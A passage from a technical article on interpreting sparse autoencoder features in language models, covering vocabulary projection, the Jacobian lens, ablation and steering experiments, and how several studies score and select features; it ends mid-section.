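In Gemma and Llama, normalising means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned weight. For $\mathbf{v} = (2, 1)$ the root mean square is about 1.58, so without the learned weights the scores become 1.58, 1.39, 0.06 and 0, in the same order as before. These scores are approximate because the model normalises the whole stream, not one feature's vector. When the rest of the stream is large, the feature has less effect than its scores suggest.

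The formula also skips every layer between the feature and the unembedding. Those layers take the feature's output as part of their input and add outputs that depend on it. Omitting them probably matters little for a feature near the end of the model, but for one near the beginning it could matter more than anything the formula includes.

### Annotating neurons in 2022

Researchers used the method on neurons before they used it on SAE features. A neuron also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so the derivation is the same. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues studied two models from 2019, a 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer, 120 in GPT-2 and 160 in WikiLM, and had graduate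 students in language processing look at the 30 tokens with the highest scores for each neuron. The students noted every pattern that appeared in at least four of the 30 tokens and marked it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). For WikiLM, whose vocabulary contains many names, they also had a "names" category.

| Share of top tokens that fit a pattern | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
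|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Output of a whole layer | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The figures for neurons and whole layers exclude patterns made up of function words or punctuation. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top of its list, along with "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The random vectors are an important control because a pattern needed only four of the 30 tokens. The students found no semantic or syntactic patterns in WikiLM's random vectors, only names. In GPT-2, they marked 4% of the random vectors' tokens as semantic, compared with 24.9% for the neurons. The projections clearly carry information about the neurons, but nearly two thirds of the GPT-2 neurons' top tokens fitted no pattern.

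Geva and colleagues believe these figures are too low. The students had no context, many of the tokens were rare words or fragments, and some patterns take specialist knowledge to recognize, such as "villages in Europe near rivers". The students spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each neuron. Judging by the low figures for whole layers, the sum of thousands of neurons' outputs seems much harder to read than the separate vectors.

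The researchers also found two uses for the lists. Increasing the weight of ten neurons in GPT-2 cut the toxicity of its text by almost half. Using the most influential neurons to predict when the model could stop computing early saved 20% of the computation on average.

### What a feature reads and what it writes

With SAE features there are two vectors to project. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore make two lists for each feature. The write list comes from the decoder direction and the unembedding matrix, as above. For the read list, they multiply the encoder direction by the embedding matrix, which shows how strongly each token's embedding would drive the feature:

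$$\mathbf{r} = W_E\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}} .$$

This is a crude input test that needs no text. For EleutherAI's feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the read list could show "stop" but not the condition. The test is most informative in the early layers, where the residual stream still consists largely of the token's own embedding.

Liu and Deng applied both projections to published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. An important difference is that the Gemma models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama-3.1-8B has two separate ones.

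To decide automatically whether a list is coherent, Liu and Deng tried 23 measures and kept three:

- Spelling similarity among the top ten tokens. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The similarity is one minus this distance divided by the length of the longer string, averaged over all pairs. "Http" and "https" differ by one character out of five, for a similarity of 0.8. "Ice" and "frozen" get only 0.17.
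- Embedding similarity, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. In the small example above, "ice" and "frozen" have a similarity of almost 1.
- The entropy of the top 100 tokens. The scores become probabilities $p_i$ that add up to one over these hundred tokens, and the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. It is highest, at ln 100 ≈ 4.605, if all hundred have the same probability. Low entropy counts as good.

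Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if it passes all three tests. They set each cut-off at the median for one layer of the model and use it in every other layer. For write lists, this calibration layer is about two thirds of the way through the model.

Several of the features that pass at that layer of Gemma-2-9B are easy to interpret. One promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold", and another promotes "your" in several languages. A third promotes "trust" along with "distrust" and "mistrust", so closely related opposites can pass. The list "Ex", "EX", "exh", "EXC", "eks", "exc" also passes, although its members seem to share letters rather than a meaning. The spelling test probably rejects some lists whose words do belong together, such as the names of the planets, because their spellings differ.

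### Cut-offs and layers

On average over all layers, 24.01% of the write lists in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% of those in Gemma-2-9B pass. One shouldn't conclude that about a quarter of SAE features are semantic. The scores vary continuously, with no gap that would suggest a natural cut-off, and at the calibration layer each test passes half the features by construction. Liu and Deng repeated the count with looser and stricter cut-offs:

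| Percentile used for the cut-offs | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (loose) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50 (as published) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75 (strict) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The published cut-offs for write lists also differ in strictness between models. In Gemma-2-9B, a write list needs an entropy below 0.55, roughly that of a probability spread evenly over 1.7 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B the limit is 2.91, equivalent to about 18 tokens. For read lists, the limits in all three models lie between 4.597 and 4.605, practically at the maximum. A feature can pass with its scores spread almost evenly over a hundred tokens, so passing is little evidence that it favours a few words.

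The differences between layers are much more robust to the choice of cut-offs. In both Gemma models, the share of features with a coherent write list is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it starts near zero and climbs to more than 50% in the last layer, while the share with a coherent read list is very high in the first layers and almost zero after the first third of the model. When Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs across the whole range in the table, the rank correlation with the published profile stayed above 0.95 for write lists but fell as low as 0.72 for read lists.

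Liu and Deng conclude that Llama's early features specialise in recognising input tokens and its late features in predicting output tokens. The same may well be true of Gemma, but this is harder to see because Gemma uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. If an early Gemma feature writes the current token's embedding back into the stream, the projection will list that token as a word the feature promotes, even if the feature only records that the token is present. In Gemma-2-9B, a feature's encoder and decoder directions are also fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, so its read and write lists often overlap. A coherent write list from an early layer of Gemma is therefore weak evidence about the feature's output.

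### Comparing the lists with a judge and with the running model

To check the three measures, Liu and Deng used a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to judge whether a feature's top five tokens express one coherent meaning. The judge wasn't shown how the feature had scored. For each of six combinations of model and projection, they took 1,000 features that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three from each of eight layers. The judge's answers matched the test results about 91% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, since half of the features had passed. The average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83.

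That is high, but it leaves out every feature that passed one or two of the tests. Those are the hard cases, and continuous scores are bound to produce many of them. Some of the judge's instructions were also debatable. For example, the judge had to reject lists dominated by common words such as "the" and "a", which Geva and colleagues' students could have counted as a syntactic pattern.

A coherent list doesn't show that the feature affects these words when the model runs. Liu and Deng tested this by ablation in eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 100 features per layer that had passed all three tests. For each feature, they ran the model on the passage that activates it most, cut off at the token where the activation peaks. Then they ablated the feature and measured how much the logit of its highest-scoring token changed. For comparison, they ablated a second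 feature that was active at the same token, had failed all three tests, and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

Across layers, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the features that had passed and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. The feature that had passed had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. In Gemma, the effect was largest in layer 40, the latest layer tested, which is expected if the projection leaves out less when fewer layers follow.

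The experiment shows that the projection can find a word whose logit depends on the feature. The huge gap between the two groups is less informative, because Liu and Deng chose the word from the top of the first feature's list and had no reason to expect the comparison feature to affect it. They also matched the length of the decoder directions but apparently not the activations. The first feature was at its peak, so removing it may simply have taken more out of the stream. Finally, they report the size of the change without its sign, so the published figures don't confirm that the logit went down, as it should if the feature was promoting the word. Raising a feature's activation and examining the text the model generates can test more directly whether the feature promotes a word.

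### Features that direct attention

A feature can have a clear function and still have an incoherent write list. Each layer's attention part has several heads. At each position, a head computes a query, which represents the information to look for, and a key, which represents the information available at that position. The better a query matches an earlier position's key, the more the head copies from that position. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the query or key matrix of a head in the next layer shows how the feature would change that head's queries or keys.

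Liu and Deng used this to calculate how much each feature would attend to every other feature if each stood alone at its position. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten features. Query specialists make up 39.5% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 53.8% in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Key hubs, which attract a large share of attention from at least ten other features, are much rarer, at 0.9% to 6.2%. These figures depend on the thresholds and on an artificial setup in which all the features in the SAE (more than 16,000 for Gemma-2-9B) compete for attention, although at most a few hundred would be active together in a real text.

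In the running model, ablating a query specialist typically changed the next layer's attention around 100 times as much as ablating a comparison feature. For key hubs the factor was 9 to 37, but ablating a hub changed the attention it received from each later position by only roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

Features don't divide sharply into those that promote words and those that direct attention. In Gemma, features with coherent write lists tend to have lower attention scores than other features, but the two groups' scores overlap substantially. In Llama's early layers, features with coherent read lists can have higher scores. So a coherent list of promoted words may describe only part of what a feature does, and an incoherent list doesn't show that the feature has no specific function. Yao and colleagues' definition doesn't cover features whose only consistent effect is on attention.

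### Suppressed words

The bottom of the list can be as informative as the top. Reversing the vector in the first example to (−2, −1) gives "tax" a score of 0, "the" −0.1, "frozen" −2.2 and "ice" −2.5. The suppressed words are now clearly related, but the promoted ones are not. Liu and Deng's tests would reject a feature like this because they use only the top of the list. Yao and colleagues' output condition would also reject it.

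Results from older models suggest that promotion is more important than suppression. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues looked at cases where a layer's neurons displaced the leading candidate for the next word. The ten most influential neurons gave that word an average score of 0.1, so they generally displaced it by promoting other words rather than by suppressing it. Some neurons do suppress words, though, since individual neurons gave the displaced word scores as low as −3.6.

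### Early layers and the Jacobian lens

Vocabulary projection treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were already in the form that the unembedding takes as input. The logit lens relies on the same assumption when it applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens to correct for what the later layers do.

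A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of an output changes when one slightly changes each entry of an input. Here the input is the residual stream $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The Jacobian differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

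$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

This gives one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. Ignoring normalisation, a feature's scores are then $W_U J_\ell \mathbf{v}$ instead of $W_U\mathbf{v}$. Plain projection is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, meaning the later layers leave the vector unchanged on average.

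To see the difference, take an early feature with $\mathbf{v} = (-1, 2)$ and the same four tokens. Plain projection puts "tax" first with a score of 2.5, and gives "ice" 0. Now suppose the later layers on average turn vectors clockwise by 90 degrees:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\mathbf{v} = (2, 1).$$

This is the vector from the first example, so the lens ranks "ice" and "frozen" highest. Plainly projecting the same feature through the same unembedding matrix would have led us to conclude that the feature was about tax.

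Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, using six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found this concept more reliably in all six sets, though by a modest margin in two. In one example, reaching the answer "red" requires the intermediate concept Mars. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it shows "vah", "valea" and "general". The two methods agree in the last few layers. These comparisons used the whole residual stream, not single SAE features, but an SAE feature's vector is in the same space, so plain projection probably has the same weakness for features in the lower layers.

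The tuned lens, an earlier correction, also fits one map per layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to give the answer early. In the Mars example, it shows "red" from about two fifths of the way through the model. A map can predict the next word well without accurately describing what a vector contributes.

The Jacobian lens also has limitations. It can't be computed from the weights alone because its matrix requires running the model on text, although ten passages were enough for it to beat the other two lenses. Its average includes later positions, so a word can rank high because the feature makes the model more likely to say it later, rather than as the next token. In the first third of the model, its word lists are still mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing that words could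 express or contain something the lens misses.

### Fragments and concepts without a word

Both methods can only list tokens, and many words consist of several. When Claude read a scenario in which it could blackmail someone, the Jacobian lens listed "black" and "ext", apparently the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". For photosynthesis it listed "phot". A reader who knows the text can work out the full words, but an automatic test given only "black" might classify it as a colour. Gurnee and colleagues also built a version for whole words, using the model's average internal state just before each of about 12,700 common words. It correctly lists "blackmail", but someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word requires a few hundred runs of the model.

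For other features, the vocabulary has no suitable word. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the decoder directions of SAE features and used kurtosis, which is also used to measure selectivity, to measure how sharply each feature's scores peak on a few tokens. One of the sharpest features promotes "limit" in several forms and languages. It is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model isn't about to write "limit", so the word names the concept but isn't a prediction of the next token.

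Most features have no such peak. Features with a sharp peak, excluding those that mainly predict the next token, made up at most about 15% of the SAE, depending on the layer. The researchers' examples of features without a sharp peak include one for the loop variable in a loop that counts down, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headings in academic papers. All three seem to have clear inputs, but their top tokens are unrelated to those inputs.

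Features for position are likely to have the same problem, since no token means "46 characters into the line". Claude uses its position in a line to decide where to break it, and Gurnee and colleagues report that it can do so without the count appearing in the Jacobian lens. But when they asked the model to count the characters silently, "forty" did appear at the end of a 40-character line. The model can hold the same fact in a form that the lens can show as words and in a form that it can't. An SAE feature for the second form would fail the output criterion however reliably it tracked the position.

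## Testing a feature's effect by changing its activation

To measure a feature's effect, researchers change its activation while the model runs and compare the output with that of a normal run. The list of words a feature promotes only predicts this effect, because later layers can react to what the feature writes. Suppose the list gives "ice" a score of 2.5, but raising the feature's activation by 1 also makes a later neuron lower the logit of "ice" by 2. The logit then rises by only 0.5. Later layers can also promote words that aren't on the list. For example, they may use a feature that records that the current word is "primary" to promote "school".

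### Ablation and steering

Take a feature with decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$ and activation $f$ at some token, and suppose we want its activation to be $f'$ instead. We replace the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (f' - f)\,\mathbf{v}$$

and let the remaining layers run as usual. Ablation sets $f'$ to zero. Steering usually sets it above $f$, often far above any value the feature reaches in ordinary text, although researchers also use negative values to suppress a concept.

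Ablation keeps the model close to its normal state, but it only works on text where the feature is active, and its effect may be small if other features do the same thing. Steering works on any text, but a large $f'$ can produce a residual stream unlike any the later layers received in training, so the result may be poor evidence of the feature's normal role.

Cunningham and colleagues tested an apostrophe feature by ablating it, or removing it from the model's activations. This lowered the logits of about 12,000 tokens, so a lower logit alone isn't informative. The important result is that the logit of "s" fell the most. The feature doesn't activate on every apostrophe. Cunningham and colleagues found two other apostrophe features, one for contexts such as "we'll" and one for contexts such as "don't". This fits the ablation result, because the apostrophes in those words are followed by "ll"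 and "t" rather than "s".

They also tested groups of features by copying activations from one sentence to another. The sentence "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saved the features' activations, and inserted some of them into the original run. They did the same with principal components, which are the directions along which the model's internal vectors vary most. They needed fewer SAE features than principal components to bring the prediction equally close to that of the "Vanessa" sentence.

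### Averaging over random prompts

A single prompt can mislead, since the same feature may have different effects in different texts. The token-change method therefore raises the feature on many random prompts and averages the change in each token's logit. If $z_t(p)$ is the logit of token $t$ after prompt $p$, and $z'_t(p)$ is the same logit with the feature raised, the token change over $N$ prompts is

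$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[z'_t(p_n) - z_t(p_n)\right].$$

Suppose that on three prompts the logit of "ice" changes by 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, and the logit of "Paris" changes by 2.0, −1.1 and −0.9. The average changes are 1.2 and 0, so "ice" goes to the top of the list and "Paris" drops out, although "Paris" had the largest single change.

The result is a ranked list of tokens, like the one from vocabulary projection, but it includes the effects of all later layers. For very small changes, the method is close to the Jacobian lens, except that it measures effects only on the next token. Because the token change is an average over contexts, a feature that promotes "Paris" in some contexts and suppresses it in others can have a token change of zero for that word, even if its effect in each context is large. The result also depends on how much one raises the feature's activation.

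### An input score and an output score

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared what activates a feature with what the feature does to the output. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (2,600 and 4,200 in total), using SAEs with about 16,000 features each. For each feature, they used vocabulary projection to list the 20 tokens the feature promotes most.

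The input score uses between 20 and 100 passages that strongly activate the feature. From each passage they took the token with the highest activation. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the score is the fraction of them that are on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

If the strongest token is on the list in 37 of 45 passages, for example, the input score is 0.82.

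The output score comes from running the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Arad and colleagues raised the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature at that point. They then looked at $\ell^*$, the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they calculated

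$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. In the normal run, the best-placed listed token ranks 5,000th with a probability of 0.00001, so

$$P_{\text{normal}} = (1 - 5{,}000/256{,}000) \times 0.00001 \approx 0.0000098.$$

After steering, a listed token ranks first with a probability of 0.6, so $P_{\text{steered}}$ is almost exactly 0.6, and so is the output score.

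The rank hardly matters in this formula. A token at rank $r$ can't have a probability above $1/r$, so the rank factor never lowers $P$ by more than $1/|V|$, about 0.000004 here. The output score is therefore almost equal to the probability of the most likely listed token, and features that promote many words about equally get a low score. If steering gave each of the 20 tokens a probability of 4.5%, their combined probability would be 90%, but the output score would be only 0.045.

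### What the scores show

In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. Arad and colleagues conclude that most features are either input features, which capture patterns in the text, or output features, which influence the words the model generates.

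Two features, tested with the prompt "She saw a", illustrate the difference. The first, from layer 8, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and forms of "primary" top its list. At medium strength the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school". The second, from layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and forms of "hair" top its list. At the best strength the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it repeated "hair".

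Arad and colleagues count the "primary" feature as a steering failure. But the steered text mentions teachers and schools, as one would expect if the later layers responded as if the word "primary" had just occurred. The feature seems to have a consistent effect on vocabulary, which the output score doesn't capture because "school" isn't among the projected tokens. A low output score shows only that the projection's prediction was wrong for this prompt and strength, so the feature may still have a coherent output.

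The input score has a similar limitation. It measures only whether the activating tokens are also on the projected list, not whether the feature's inputs are related to each other, so a feature with perfectly coherent inputs can score 0. If the list for the apostrophe feature contained "s" but no apostrophe, the feature's input score would be 0, even though nearly all its strong activations are on apostrophes. The "hair" feature may be similar. Arad and colleagues don't show what activates it, and it could well respond to descriptions of people's appearance just before the word "hair".

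It is therefore unsurprising that high input and output scores rarely occur together. A feature with a high input score activates on the same words that its projection lists. To score high on output too, it would have to make the model produce one of those words next, and texts seldom repeat a word immediately. Some features do score fairly high on both, and these often promote a word that typically follows the one they activate on. One feature from layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its list, and steering with it produced "lenses", which is further down. The finding doesn't show how often features meet both the input and output criteria.

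### Selecting features for steering

Even so, the output score may help people who want to steer a model. Arad and colleagues used each feature to steer the continuation of 50 short prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared per text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The average also rose among later-layer features alone, from about 0.8, so dropping early layers doesn't fully explain the gain. However, the output score and this measure of success use the same 20 tokens, so one would expect them to agree.

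AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, is a more independent test. A model has to follow an instruction while including a given concept in its answer, and a language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. Arad and colleagues used features from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The table compares their results with those in the AxBench paper.

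| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

LoRA trains a small set of additional weights on texts containing the concept, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples. Prompting adds an instruction to the model's input to include the concept.

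Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, measured against the first-reported scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the strictest filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31, so the rest of the gain must have other causes. They suggest the choice of instructions and an unstable judge. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while the original benchmark used GPT-4o. The filtered averages cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the figures for the other methods cover the full set. The filter helps, but it may remove the only feature available for a particular concept that someone needs.

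Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got good results by selecting features mainly by their inputs. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag, combining precision and recall, and kept the 50 best pairs. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with these features in layers 17 and 32, keeping the part of the residual stream that the SAE couldn't reconstruct. Arad and colleagues had replaced the whole stream with the SAE's output, which can change the text even without steering. On several of the sites, steering scored close to LoRA, though prompting was still clearly better.

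Jørgensen and Hansen also removed features with output scores below 0.001, but leaving out this step made little difference. Arad and colleagues had concluded that activating inputs are little help in predicting which features will steer well. The two results are compatible because Arad and colleagues' input score measures overlap with a projected list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen measured how reliably a feature tracks a topic chosen by people. Their result is some evidence that features with coherent inputs often have matching effects.

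The comparison with LoRA has several limitations. The tags were simple, popular topics, whereas LoRA's score came from AxBench's own concepts, and prompting also did better with the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas they say the original benchmark used one strength for all. They also tuned their procedure on steering ratings from layer 32, but not layer 17. The judge wrongly gave a concept score of 0 to several texts that matched the label.

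Other methods steer with many features at once. They typically rank features by how much their activations differ between examples of wanted and unwanted output, then use the highest-ranked ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four such methods and found that increasing the number of features from 100 to 1,500 didn't steadily improve any of them. They also combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of these sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the top 100 features did.

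The advantage of SAE steering over simpler baselines depends on the task. One baseline, CAA, needs no SAE and steers with the average difference between the model's internal vectors for two contrasting sets of examples. On sentiment control in Llama-2-7B, CAA succeeded in 45.0% of cases and the four SAE methods in 45.1% to 65.6%. On knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B, where a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, CAA reached 60.3% and the SAE methods 58.5% to 59.8%.

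### Correlation and intervention

A feature can track a behaviour closely and still have no influence on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the model's internal state consists of two numbers that are always equal in natural text, and the output equals the second one. The states (1, 1) and (3, 3) then give outputs of 1 and 3, so a feature that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. But changing only the first number, say from (1, 1) to (2, 1), leaves the output at 1. Observing natural text can't reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there.

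Their paper makes this argument in general form and compares two ways of predicting an intervention's effect. One uses a regression of the output on the feature's activation. The other uses the gradient $\nabla F$, which records how fast the output $F$ changes when one slightly changes each entry of the internal state $H$. If $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the intervention makes, the predicted effect is

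$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\right],$$

averaged over prompts. In the example, the gradient is (0, 1), and changing the state by (1, 0) gives $\alpha = 0$, which is correct. The regression predicts 1.

Guo and colleagues tested both on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model, using tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. They used the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

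The larger comparison is better evidence. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%. But the regression was at a disadvantage because it read the feature only at the last token of the prompt, where many features were never active. For these it predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Giving the regression the feature's average over all positions largely solved this problem, but it still overestimated the effects considerably.

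The gradient was also better for choosing features. The researchers steered with each candidate at a strength equal to its highest observed activation. The most influential candidate was ranked first by the gradient in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, by the importance test in 3, and by the size of the regression slope in 1.

These "discovery scores" measure how a feature's activation varies with the model's answer, not whether the feature's inputs share a concept, so the study doesn't test the input criterion. But as in the two-number example, a feature could meet that criterion by responding to exactly one concept and still have no effect on the output, if the model relies on another direction that carries the same information.

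Guo and colleagues also found that the gradient predicted a feature's effect less accurately when they steered more strongly. For tiny steps, the prediction matched the actual effect almost exactly, as expected, since a gradient describes tiny changes. When they steered by a feature's maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the features that the importance test had selected. At five times the maximum, that share rose to between 65% and 74%. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge experiment used ten times the maximum, so the feature's effect at ordinary strength may not be a scaled-down version of what they saw.

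### Unexpected results from steering

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' findings with public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and activated more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. With a steering coefficient of 2, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. With −2, it stopped naming coffee as the product that Sweden imports from Brazil for breakfast. Steering also worked with more abstract features, for regret and for hypothetical statements, but needed coefficients of 10 and 15.

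Other features gave stranger results. The only tennis feature in layer 16 changed the answer to "My favorite sport is" from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and only produced tennis at 2. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the description or the steering is at fault. Generated text is a crude measure here because it shows only the word that came out on top. Suppose each unit of steering adds 1.5 to the logit of "tennis", 0.4 to that of "soccer" and nothing to that of "baseball":

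| Word | No steering | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseball | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| soccer | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| tennis | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The most likely word changes from "baseball" to "soccer" to "tennis", although the feature always promotes "tennis" most. In this invented example, the odd answer would be a fault of the method, and the token-change method would immediately show that the feature promotes "tennis" most. If the token-change method instead showed all sports rising equally, the feature would be broader than its description.

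Experimenters also have to choose how strongly to change the activation. Too small a change has no visible effect, and too large a change makes the model repeat itself, as with "hair". The usual evidence for a safe range comes from Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, who found in 2024 that coefficients between −5 and 5 hardly affected a model's score on a test of general knowledge. Ronge and colleagues point out that this evidence is inconclusive, because a feature with no effect on anything would have given the same result.

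The studies also disagree about which layers are best for steering. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers, produced chaotic text in early layers and had little influence in late ones. Arad and colleagues found their best steering features in late layers. Ronge and colleagues' observation is qualitative, and the two groups used different models and scaled their interventions differently. Until someone runs both procedures on the same features, this disagreement is weak evidence about what late features do.

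In other cases, steering worked and exposed a problem with the feature or its description. A layer 29 feature described as "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's inputs and outputs agree, but they share the letters "coff" rather than a concept. A feature described as being about Morocco responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals", and steering affected those words too. Stronger or better-calibrated steering wouldn't make either feature represent a concept.

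A feature described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" is harder to classify. It also activated on the photographic sense of "exposure", and suppressing it removed the word from a sentence about camera settings, which suggests that the feature represents the word in all its senses. But in a text about chemical experiments, suppressing it also removed the advice to wear protective glasses, which doesn't contain the word. The feature may combine several related concepts, or the coefficient of −10 may have affected more than the feature normally does. Suppressing the feature less strongly in both texts could help to separate these explanations.

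## When a feature's inputs and outputs point to different concepts

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on business competition and promotes words for war. The passages that activate it include "only way Amazon wins this game", "triumphs on the financial side" and "a full out bidding war". The tokens it promotes most are "war" in several spellings, "wars", the Russian "войны" and the Spanish "guerra". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, described the feature as relating to bidding and offers in a competitive context when given only the passages, and to war when given only the tokens.

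Each description fits its own evidence, but neither alone lets a reader predict what the feature does. Together, they suggest that it promotes "war" where people compete without fighting, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". This reading also explains two activating passages that aren't about bidding, one about a "secular struggle" and one about "culture wars". If the combined reading is right, the feature should mostly stay inactive in a report about an invasion. The paper doesn't report testing this, so the reading remains a plausible hypothesis.

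The authors' blog post about *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives a second example. A feature in Gemma-2 2B activates most on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and its output tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The authors conclude that it promotes phrases such as "election year". As with the apostrophe feature, the promoted words often follow the activating words.

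### Testing a description on both sides

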